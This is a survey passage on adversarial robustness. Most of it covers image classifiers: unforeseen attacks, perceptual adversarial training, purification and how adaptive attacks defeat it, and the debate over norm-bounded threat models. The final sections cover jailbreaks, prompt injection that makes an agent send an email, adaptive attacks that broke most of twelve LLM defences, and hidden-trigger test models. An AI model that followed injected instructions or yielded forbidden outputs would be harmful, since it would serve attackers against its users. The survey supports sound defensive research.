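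An attacker can also combine attacks, for example by using part of the perturbation budget for rotation and the rest for noise. This lowered the accuracy of a network trained on both rotations and noise from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. For a linear classifier, mixing two norms in this way provably gives the attacker no advantage.

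Each extra attack also adds to the training time, and the list of possible attacks is endless. Dunn and colleagues showed this with a generator adjusted to fool an MNIST classifier. They added 80,000 of its images to the training data, trained the classifier until it got almost all of them right, and then adjusted the original generator again to fool the new classifier. They repeated these steps, and in the early rounds the share of images that fooled the classifier climbed back above 80% each time. The result was much the same after 30 rounds.

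### Attacks the defender has not seen

If a defender can't list every attack in advance, it makes sense to test on attacks left out of training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built the ImageNet-UA benchmark for this. They trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and scored each on six unseen attacks, comparing it with networks trained against those attacks.

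Stronger $L_\infty$ training helped only up to a point. The score was 14.0 without adversarial training and 42.3 with a training budget of 4 brightness levels, but fell to 31.8 at 32 levels. Between 4 and 32 levels, the score on $L_\infty$ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, so anyone who tested only in the training norm would have seen steady progress. The best score from training against $L_2$ attacks was higher, at 50.7.

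In a later revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues replaced the test with eight attacks on full ImageNet. One overlays rings like wood grain, one adds snowflakes, and another covers the picture with coloured polygons. The others alter the JPEG code, bend the image, pixelate it, add streaky noise or shift the colour channels in bands. Each attack has adjustable settings $\delta$, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and PGD searches over those settings within a limit. The attacker has the model's weights, and the defender may not train on any of the eight. The final score is the plain average of a model's accuracy under them, in percent:

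| Model | Clean images | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | Eight unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained against $L_\infty$ | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained against $L_2$ | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against $L_\infty$ | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

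Norm-bounded training also helps against attacks outside the norm ball, raising ResNet-50's accuracy from 1.6% to between 10% and 14%. But the best model in the table, DINOv2, had no such training and learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images. ConvNeXt-V2-large, which has no $L_\infty$ robustness, came within about three points of a smaller ConvNeXt trained for that robustness.

The averages overstate every model's robustness, because a real attacker would pick the attack that works best. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt was right 47.9% of the time under wood grain but only 2.5% under coloured polygons, so an attacker who could choose between them would reduce its accuracy to at most 2.5%. DINOv2's lowest accuracy was 14.2%, under snow.

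Some additions to training helped with little extra compute. On a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues combined $L_\infty$ training with PixMix, which blends training images with complex patterns. This raised the score from 37.3% to 45.1% and also improved accuracy on clean images. A method that trains against several norms reached 51.1%, but single-norm training with a huge supply of generated images reached the same score.

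*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares design choices for fine-tuning a pretrained network with little data. It tests 1,440 combinations of 40 pretrained networks, two training losses, three ways of fine-tuning and six datasets. Each network was trained against $L_\infty$ attacks of 4/255, then also tested against $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks and ordinary corruptions such as blur. Convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best, despite the popularity of transformers. The networks had at most 90 million parameters, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones.

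According to *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), training on several threats, redesigned losses, bigger models and ensembles have all brought only limited gains, and the last two require too much computation to be practical.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the list of attacks with a single broad one. In their perceptual adversarial training (PAT), the attack can make any change that is small in LPIPS distance, however much it changes the pixel values.

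The distance between two images is computed from the outputs of every layer of a convolutional network. At each position in a layer, the network produces a list of numbers, one per channel. Each list is scaled to length 1, so that only the relative sizes of its numbers matter, and then divided by $\sqrt{w_l h_l}$, where $w_l$ and $h_l$ are the layer's width and height, so that large layers don't dominate. Joining all the lists for an image $x$ gives $\phi(x)$, and the distance $d(x, x')$ is the $L_2$ length of $\phi(x) - \phi(x')$.

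Their strongest attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), looks for the image $x'$ that maximises

$$\max_{i \ne y} \big( Z_i(x') - Z_y(x') \big) - \lambda \max\big(0, \; d(x, x') - \varepsilon\big)$$

The first term is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. The second is zero while the image is within the perceptual budget and grows steadily as it moves outside. The attack tries different values of $\lambda$, as Carlini and Wagner did with $c$, and then moves the image back inside the budget if necessary.

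A second attack adapts PGD to a learned distance, for which the sign of the gradient is no longer the best step. If $J$ describes how $\phi$ responds to small pixel changes and $g$ is the input gradient, the best small step points along $(J^\top J)^{-1} g$. This gives more weight to directions that raise the loss a lot but barely move $\phi$. Because $J^\top J$ is far too large to invert, the attack solves for the step approximately.

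Training uses the usual min–max objective, with the condition $d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$ in place of the norm ball. The inner attack has to be fast, so Laidlaw and colleagues use a version of LPA that skips the search over $\lambda$ and the final correction. Some training images end up slightly more than $\varepsilon$ from the originals, which would not be allowed in a test but does no harm in training. The distance can be computed with a separate fixed network or with the classifier itself, in which case it changes during training.

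They tested ResNet-50 networks on the 100-class subset of ImageNet. An ordinarily trained network classified 89.1% of clean images correctly, but under attack its accuracy fell to 2.4% on recoloured images and practically zero on the rest. The table gives the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks, in percent. The "All five" column gives the share of images that a network classifies correctly under all five attacks listed before it.

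| Training | Clean | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | JPEG | Bending | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against $L_\infty$ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Against $L_2$ | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT, own distance | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

PAT did not train on any of the five attacks. Its advantage over $L_2$ training comes entirely from the bending and recolouring attacks, and it does slightly worse on the other three. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the attacks to explain why PAT's robustness is broad. Changes that people find about equally noticeable have very different $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ sizes but similar LPIPS distances, so one moderate perceptual budget covers them all. An $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ budget large enough to cover them would ruin the training.

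In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the best version of PAT classified 27.8% of images correctly under every attack. Training on the most damaging of those attacks gave 21.4% and took four times as long. The tradeoff was lower accuracy in the standard test, where PAT scored 28.7% under $L_\infty$ attacks at 8/255, compared with 49.0% for ordinary $L_\infty$ training.

LPA cuts the accuracy of PAT networks to 2.4% on the ImageNet subset and to at most 9.8% on CIFAR-10, so they are far from robust within the kind of perceptual budget they trained for. PAT's gain was also smaller on a wider test by Kaufmann and colleagues, who used their own eight attacks, again with 100 classes. PAT scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-bounded training. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised PAT's score to 29.5%.

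### Purification

In purification, the defender passes each image through a generative model, which should return a similar but more natural image, and then runs the unchanged classifier on the result. This is appealing because the defender doesn't need to know the attack.

DiffPure, the best-known recent version, adds a moderate amount of noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. At a noise level of $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.64$, for example, it multiplies the image by 0.8 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. A perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to 0.025, far below the noise, and its sign varies from pixel to pixel, so the diffusion model is unlikely to restore it.

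Recolouring is harder to remove. If the attacker shifts one colour channel by 0.3 across a patch of 100 pixels, the shift shrinks to 0.24, but the noise averaged over the patch is only 0.06, so the new colour remains visible and the model will probably rebuild it. Attacks that use a diffusion model to make the image are likely to be even harder to counter, since their results already resemble what a purifier would produce.

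Purification has a poor record against adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, an early purifier, from a claimed 46% to 9%. Diffusion purifiers take more work to attack because they use fresh noise each time and pass the image through many denoising steps. An attacker can average over the noise, but the true gradient has to pass back through every step, which normally means keeping all the intermediate results in memory.

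Segment-wise back-propagation, which Alotaibi and Ahmed list among the established techniques for attacking image models, gets around the memory problem. The attacker divides the denoising into segments and stores only the image at the start of each. Working backwards, they rerun one segment at a time to recover its intermediate results. With 100 steps in ten segments, they need to hold the details of only ten steps at once, but must do roughly one extra run of the purifier. A long denoising chain therefore slows the attack, but the attacker can still compute the gradient.

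Papers on new purifiers still report high accuracy on unseen norms. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports 65.1% accuracy for its best version on CIFAR-10 under $L_1$ attacks with a budget of 12 and 73.6% under $L_2$ attacks with a budget of 1, compared with 49.6% and 63.3% for ADBM, a purifier from 2025. Like all accuracies measured with attacks, these are upper bounds on robustness. Given PixelDefend's history, a lead of 10 or 15 points is weak evidence of better robustness unless each purifier faced an attack designed for it. $L_1$ and $L_2$ noise is also the easy case for a purifier, for the reason above.

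### Abstention and the bird-or-bicycle challenge

A model that is allowed to decline to answer doesn't have to classify every strange image correctly. The simplest scheme is to answer only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. This fails against attacks that aim for high confidence, as Carlini and Wagner's can when $\kappa$ is raised, so the model also has to learn when to assign low confidence. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, a method by Stutz and colleagues resists unseen kinds of perturbation but has to reject some inputs. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) combines adversarial training with abstention, and checks whether its comparison of methods under $L_\infty$ attacks also holds under $L_2$ attacks and at other perturbation budgets.

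The contest that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2018 removed the budgets altogether. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, announced it that September. Attackers could photograph birds, render them in 3D, edit pictures or generate new ones. The rules tried to make the task as easy as possible for the defenders:

1. **Labels.** At least three people look at each submitted image. All of them must say that it definitely shows a bird and definitely no bicycle, or the reverse. The object must fill at least half the picture, with nothing cut off or hidden, and paintings and toys don't count. One doubtful judge is enough to reject the image.
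2. **Abstention.** The model answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". On a private set of clean images it may abstain on at most 20%, and it must get all the rest right. On attackers' images it may abstain as often as it likes.
3. **Breaking a defence.** One confident error on a valid image is enough. Defenders can appeal to a review board if they think the image is ambiguous.
4. **Winning.** The first defence to last 90 days takes half the prize money. The clock starts when the review board, or the defenders themselves, put up a small reward for breaking it. The proposal left the size of the main prize open.

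The 20% cap prevents a model from winning by never answering. The cap doesn't apply to attackers' images, though, so someone who only wants to disrupt a service could do so by making the model abstain, which wouldn't count as an attack under the contest's rules.

Rule 3 is extremely demanding. If a model were confidently wrong about one bird photograph in a million, an attacker with a few million photographs would probably find an error without altering any of them. Each team could submit only ten images a day, but attackers had the model, so they could search privately and submit only the images that worked.

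The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. The first added $L_\infty$ noise to 1,000 images using SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries. The second rotated and shifted 1,000 images. The third applied Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's boundary attack, which limits $L_2$ distance, to 100 images. The table shows percentage accuracy when the models answer on 80% of images.

| Defence | Clean | Ordinary corruptions | Rotation and shift | SPSA | Boundary attack |
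|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8 | 74.6 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | 100 | 99.2 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence of how a defence will do in the real contest. Brown and colleagues themselves published a "defence" a few lines long that stops both noise attacks, the boundary attack and SPSA. It adds a little random noise to the image and reports only 0 or 1 instead of a probability. The noise keeps moving the decision boundary, so the boundary attack can't follow it, and the rounded output gives SPSA no slope to estimate. The defence doesn't stop the rotation attack, because that attack tries every rotation.

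After Qin and Uesato's entry, the organisers said they were verifying it and preparing to launch the full contest. In their last public notice, they were still inviting entries to the warm-up, so the main contest appears never to have opened. If so, no defence has gone through the contest's 90-day test.

### Why no certificate covers everything people would label the same

The contest relied on a waiting period because nobody could write down the property to be proved. A norm-ball certificate covers the images within a set distance of the original, so a computer can check whether any given image is among them. What a defender would like to prove about unrestricted attacks is

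$$f(x') = o(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } o(x') = o(x)$$

where $o$ gives the label that people would choose. Deciding which images this covers takes a person, one image at a time. If $x$ is a bird, the statement also covers every recognisable picture of a bird, so proving it for one image of each class would amount to proving that the classifier never makes a mistake on anything people can label. And an exact formula for $o$, which the proof would need, would already be a perfect classifier.

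No formula defines even the narrower set of changes that people can't notice. Laidlaw and colleagues say that nobody can compute this set without a human in the loop, so they settled for LPIPS. A certificate for an LPIPS budget would prove robustness only within a distance measured from one neural network's internal responses, and that distance might not match what people perceive.

Defenders can still certify robustness to any set of changes they can define, such as rotations of up to 30 degrees. But separate proofs for rotations and $L_\infty$ noise don't automatically cover a rotated image with noise added, the combination that greatly reduced accuracy in Tramèr and Boneh's tests.

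Certificates can cover far less than the range of images people recognise. Dunn and colleagues used newly generated digits to attack five MNIST classifiers that had $L_\infty$ certificates. Such certificates typically cover changes of up to about 0.1 per pixel. Among ten generated digits chosen because they looked much like ordinary MNIST, the shortest $L_\infty$ distance to any training image was 0.838.

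## Whether the norm-bounded threat model is worth studying

Both certificates and adversarial training work best inside a norm ball, where few real attackers have any reason to stay. Gilmer and colleagues made this complaint in 2018 about dozens of papers that presented robustness to small perturbations as a security measure. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Research that claims to improve security should model attackers who could plausibly exist.
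2. Plausible attackers seldom need a change that people cannot detect.
3. Even for an attacker who does need one, a norm is a poor measure of what people can detect.
4. Defences against norm-bounded perturbations therefore do little for security.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, though some researchers reply that security was never their aim. The third is also fairly hard to dispute, since shifting an image by one pixel can exceed the usual norm bounds many times over. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise and whether the conclusion follows.

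### Knocking over the stop sign

Papers on defences often motivated their work with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues ask what a person who wanted cars to crash at an intersection would actually do. Computing a subtle alteration takes expertise, and the result might not work on the model the car uses, in different light, or from another angle. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down would work against any model in any weather, and it requires no knowledge of machine learning.

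Wind knocks signs over, and some intersections lack a sign they should have. Self-driving cars therefore have to be safe when a sign is missing, and a car designed for that can also handle a sign its classifier fails to detect. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that such a car would benefit from a classifier that resists faint noise but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

Later tests on real cars support them. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put published sticker attacks on stop signs and speed-limit signs and drove up to them in four commercial car models. They tried 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and car. Two combinations hid the sign every time and the other 28 never did, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

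Part of the reason may be that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. A sticker meant to hide a sign has to work every time the car could detect the sign. If it works 90% of the time and the car has 20 independent chances, the sign stays hidden with a probability of only $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$. Making a car detect a sign that isn't there is easier, because one false detection is enough. An attack that works 10% of the time would succeed at least once in 20 chances with a probability of about 88%. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some hiding attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% worked at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

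Crude attacks on driverless cars have already happened. Fortune (2023) reported in July that a protest group in San Francisco had used a video to tell people to place a traffic cone gently on the hood of an empty robotaxi. One organiser, quoted by KQED, was amused that a common traffic cone could disable a car backed by billions of dollars of investment. Unlike the attacker in the example, the protesters wanted to stop the cars, not crash them.

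### Do real attackers stay inside the ball?

Gilmer and colleagues found the same weakness in other popular examples. One paper described a cheque with faint alterations that make a bank's machine read a larger amount. But the bank would reverse the payment as soon as a teller compared the picture of the cheque with the transaction, so ordinary forgery might work better. Another paper proposed glasses that mislead a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance. An attacker who could choose would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, because it would also fool the guard.

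In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) say there is abundant evidence that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security practitioners have therefore given defences a low priority. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, the same group considers blind changes, which require no queries and no knowledge of the model, the most practical attacks on network intrusion detectors.

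This evidence is biased because people are more likely to discover crude attacks than subtle ones. It is also more relevant to the use of gradients than to norm limits. For example, the gradient attack by Nasr and colleagues on Gmail's file classifier was realistic, but the attacker could change any number of bytes.

A norm limit is sometimes justified. Gilmer and colleagues exempt from their criticism earlier work on spam that restricted how many features of a message the attacker could change, because it included a realistic reason for the limit. But they knew of no applied work that used the standard norm-bounded rules to secure a real system.

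### The price of robustness

Gilmer and colleagues also argue that a defence can make a system less secure. In what they call the test set attack, an attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, so any loss of accuracy on clean images helps the attacker. If robust training raises the error rate from 5% to 13%, a typical increase on CIFAR-10, this attacker needs about 8 attempts on average instead of 20.

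Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others on this point in a separate passage. He thinks the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. FGSM produces a single point for each image, so the errors it finds occupy no volume, but they are so predictable that anyone with the model can exploit them. He would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. In one comparison he cites, a robust model was worth using only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs.

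Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn this into a formula. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacks as on anything else. Their error rates are then

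$$\underbrace{(1-p)(1-A) + p}_{\text{ordinary}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{1 - A + z}_{\text{robust}}$$

These are equal when $z = pA$. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. With the 7.9-point gap that Bunzel measured on CIFAR-10, attacks would have to make up more than 8.3% of inputs.

The answer changes if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary error. With the same 7.9-point gap and attacks at 1% of inputs, the robust model breaks even when a successful attack does about nine times as much harm as an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues think the ratio could be far higher for a bank, which may recover money from a mistaken loan to an honest customer but not from a fraudster who has moved it abroad. The robust model can therefore be the better choice, but only if it resists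 the attacks that people really use. If it resists only small perturbations and the fraudster uses something else, the bank loses accuracy without gaining protection.

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight reported attacks and found robust models most useful when a data leak has exposed the model or when a company ships the model to its customers. The antivirus product Cylance was an example of the second case. Outsiders worked out which strings it treated as signs of harmless software and added them to malware to get it past the detector. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in this case. But the malware only had to keep running, so these attackers had no norm limit either.

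### "Necessary but not sufficient"

The best-known reply is *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Goodfellow, Carlini, Mądry and six other researchers. They concede that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited" and that robustness within it doesn't imply robustness to realistic attackers. But they say that a model that lacks norm-bounded robustness will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. An attacker who can change a picture in any way that preserves its content can also change it very slightly, so a classifier that fails on slight changes can't be secure against that attacker.

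This answers part of the critique by showing that some kinds of security require robustness to small perturbations, even if it would be odd for an attacker to exploit only that weakness. But the requirement applies only to attackers who can control pixel values precisely and who have the model, a good surrogate or enough queries. Somebody putting stickers on a road sign may not meet either condition.

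A system may be secure even if its classifier is not robust to norm-bounded attacks. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a voice assistant could notify its owner whenever it receives a command, which would expose hidden commands. The iPhone's face unlock checks a depth map as well as a picture. Raff and colleagues recommend measures such as making users register with a credit card before they can query a model, auditing a random sample of predictions, and retraining every few months so that old attacks stop working.

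Robustness within the norm ball can be a poor place to start even though it is necessary for broader robustness. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm ball as a toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. Instead, the best defences trained directly on the metric, and their robustness did not seem to extend to other threat models. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this on Mądry's MNIST network, then the best defence under the standard rules. They reduced its accuracy to 0% by making arbitrary changes to the background, leaving each digit and a two-pixel margin around it untouched. Drawing a line across the digit in a random direction also caused misclassifications, with a median of only six queries, and the digits remained legible under both attacks.

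Later results are slightly more favorable. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, norm-bounded training gave ResNet-50 some protection against eight unseen attacks, but the network still misclassified more than 85% of the attacked images.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues warn in *Position* (2025) that a certified model can certify the wrong label for an already attacked image. They worry that companies will trust the word "guaranteed" and neglect other precautions. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns where not to look for adversarial examples, so Cullen and colleagues would show the certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

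### An exact problem, still unsolved

Another defence of the norm ball is that it makes claims exact and lets a computer score them. This could make the problem a good one to work on even if, as critics argue, the attacker is unrealistic.

The exactness of norm bounds has mattered in practice. If a paper claims 50% accuracy at 8/255, anyone with the model can try to refute it, but nobody can refute a claim of robustness to "realistic changes" until someone specifies which changes count. Gilmer and colleagues grant that clear rules helped the field grow. They object that robust accuracy is too hard to compute, which led to a cycle in which later work overturned published figures, for 18 defences by mid-2018. But other researchers could overturn those figures only because the claims were definite. Under vaguer rules, equally weak defences might have kept their reputations for longer.

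Gilmer and colleagues suggested another test that a computer could score. Researchers would agree on families of changes that preserve content, keep some of those families out of training, and measure accuracy on them. The benchmark of eight unseen attacks works in much the same way. It is closer to real conditions than a norm ball, but somebody still has to choose the eight attacks, and a real attacker can use others.

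Another argument is that if researchers can't make progress on carefully limited problems, they have little hope with broader ones, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues say in their 2026 position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench still gets about a quarter of images wrong at 8/255, more than a decade after Szegedy and colleagues described the problem. This is a good reason to distrust claims of robustness to unrestricted attacks, but a weaker reason to keep working on the norm ball, which may be hard partly for reasons specific to it. For instance, some of the remaining errors are on images that people can no longer label either.

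Finally, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives two reasons to study small perturbations that don't involve an attacker. They show how differently people and machines make decisions, even on tasks where machines are more accurate. They also help to test for rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it, whereas a deliberate search might find the failure quickly. (A search inside a norm ball will find only failures that lie inside it, so it says little about fog or a tilted camera.)

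Gilmer and colleagues do not dispute these reasons. They recommend presenting the work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security, and Goodfellow adds in a footnote that such basic research may help security later. They criticized papers that promised protection from attackers, so pointing out that the work has value apart from security does not answer their critique.

### Language models have no original to stay close to

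Much of this research has moved from image classifiers to large language models, where researchers have largely stopped using the norm ball. Rando and colleagues explain why. For a classifier, the right answer depends on the input, so researchers limited the change to the input to make sure the old label still applied. Chatbot developers, by contrast, want to rule out certain outputs altogether, such as instructions for building explosives. An attack that gets a model to produce such an output is called a jailbreak.

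In the notation used for images, where $o$ gives the right label, an attack on a classifier succeeds if

$$f(x') \ne o(x')$$

If $H$ is the set of forbidden outputs, a jailbreak succeeds if

$$f(x') \in H$$

The second condition does not include a right answer that depends on $x'$. The attacker has no original prompt whose meaning must be preserved, so there is no input on which to center a norm ball. Attackers may write any prompt they like, and in some threat models they may also retrain the model.

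Without a norm bound, it is harder to define what counts as an attack. If the only condition is that the model produces harmful text, a user could meet it by typing a harmful passage and asking the model to repeat it, but this reveals no interesting weakness. Rando and colleagues note that no agreed standard separates such trivial attacks from real ones.

Measuring success is harder too, because nobody has a formal definition of $H$. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as harmful, even if the answer is useless. Non-experts aren't much better at judging whether instructions for a bomb would work. A defence that filters outputs the same way the judge does can also get a nearly perfect score and still fail wherever the judge is wrong. A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe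 by this measure, so testers have to measure usefulness as well.

The two problems don't always occur together. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, for example to make it send an email. Success is easy to check because the agent either sent the email or didn't, but the attacker can still write anything.

Progress is difficult to track because a failed attack is only weak evidence that a model is robust. Gradient-based attacks work well on pixels, but an attacker can't adjust words and symbols by tiny amounts. Rando and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that human experts found better jailbreaks than automated methods did. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers often can't repeat a test. In 2025, attackers who adapted their methods to each target defeated most of twelve published defences for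 language models, although most of the twelve had originally reported almost no successful attacks.

Rando and colleagues consider several objections to their pessimism. One is that researchers are finally working on the real problem, roughly as Gilmer and colleagues had asked. Another is that the task is now simpler, because a classifier must label only some pictures "guacamole", while a chatbot must never explain how to build a bomb. They answer that people can express the same knowledge in many ways, or obtain it through a series of harmless-looking questions. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but see little improvement in the worst case.

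### Keeping the measurements without the ball

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, accept most of this diagnosis and propose narrower tests. One would study a single, easily recognised kind of output, such as slurs, which a program can detect much more reliably than harm in general. Separate tests would also stop benchmarks from mixing unrelated behaviours. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, though the developers of some models never tried to prevent it.

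Their other proposal is to train a model to keep a key secret unless the user enters a hidden trigger. The tester then knows that a successful input exists and can check the output exactly, so a failed attack must have missed that input. This partly restores a test that worked well for images. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace the whole picture, so a failure means that the attack or the evaluation is faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit, and without a known successful input, the tester can't tell whether the model is robust or the attack is weak.

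Schwinn and colleagues offer these tests as a complement to work on real systems, and they discuss the objection that such tests can miss real weaknesses. Image defences that did well inside the norm ball failed against simple colour changes. Rewording a harmful request got past most leading chatbots of the time, a weakness discovered by people rather than by automated attacks. Testing a model alone would also miss the filters and monitoring that companies put around it.

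Rando and colleagues disagree with them less than the two titles suggest. They too want exact, limited problems for scientific work. For security work, they think demonstrating an attack on a real system can be worthwhile even when nobody can measure the harm precisely, and they ask researchers to say which kind of work they are doing. The hidden key is clearly a problem for scientific work. Gilmer and colleagues could object that no criminal wants a made-up key, just as no criminal needs to stay within 8/255. The objection would matter only if a company treated a good score as evidence that its chatbot was safe to release.
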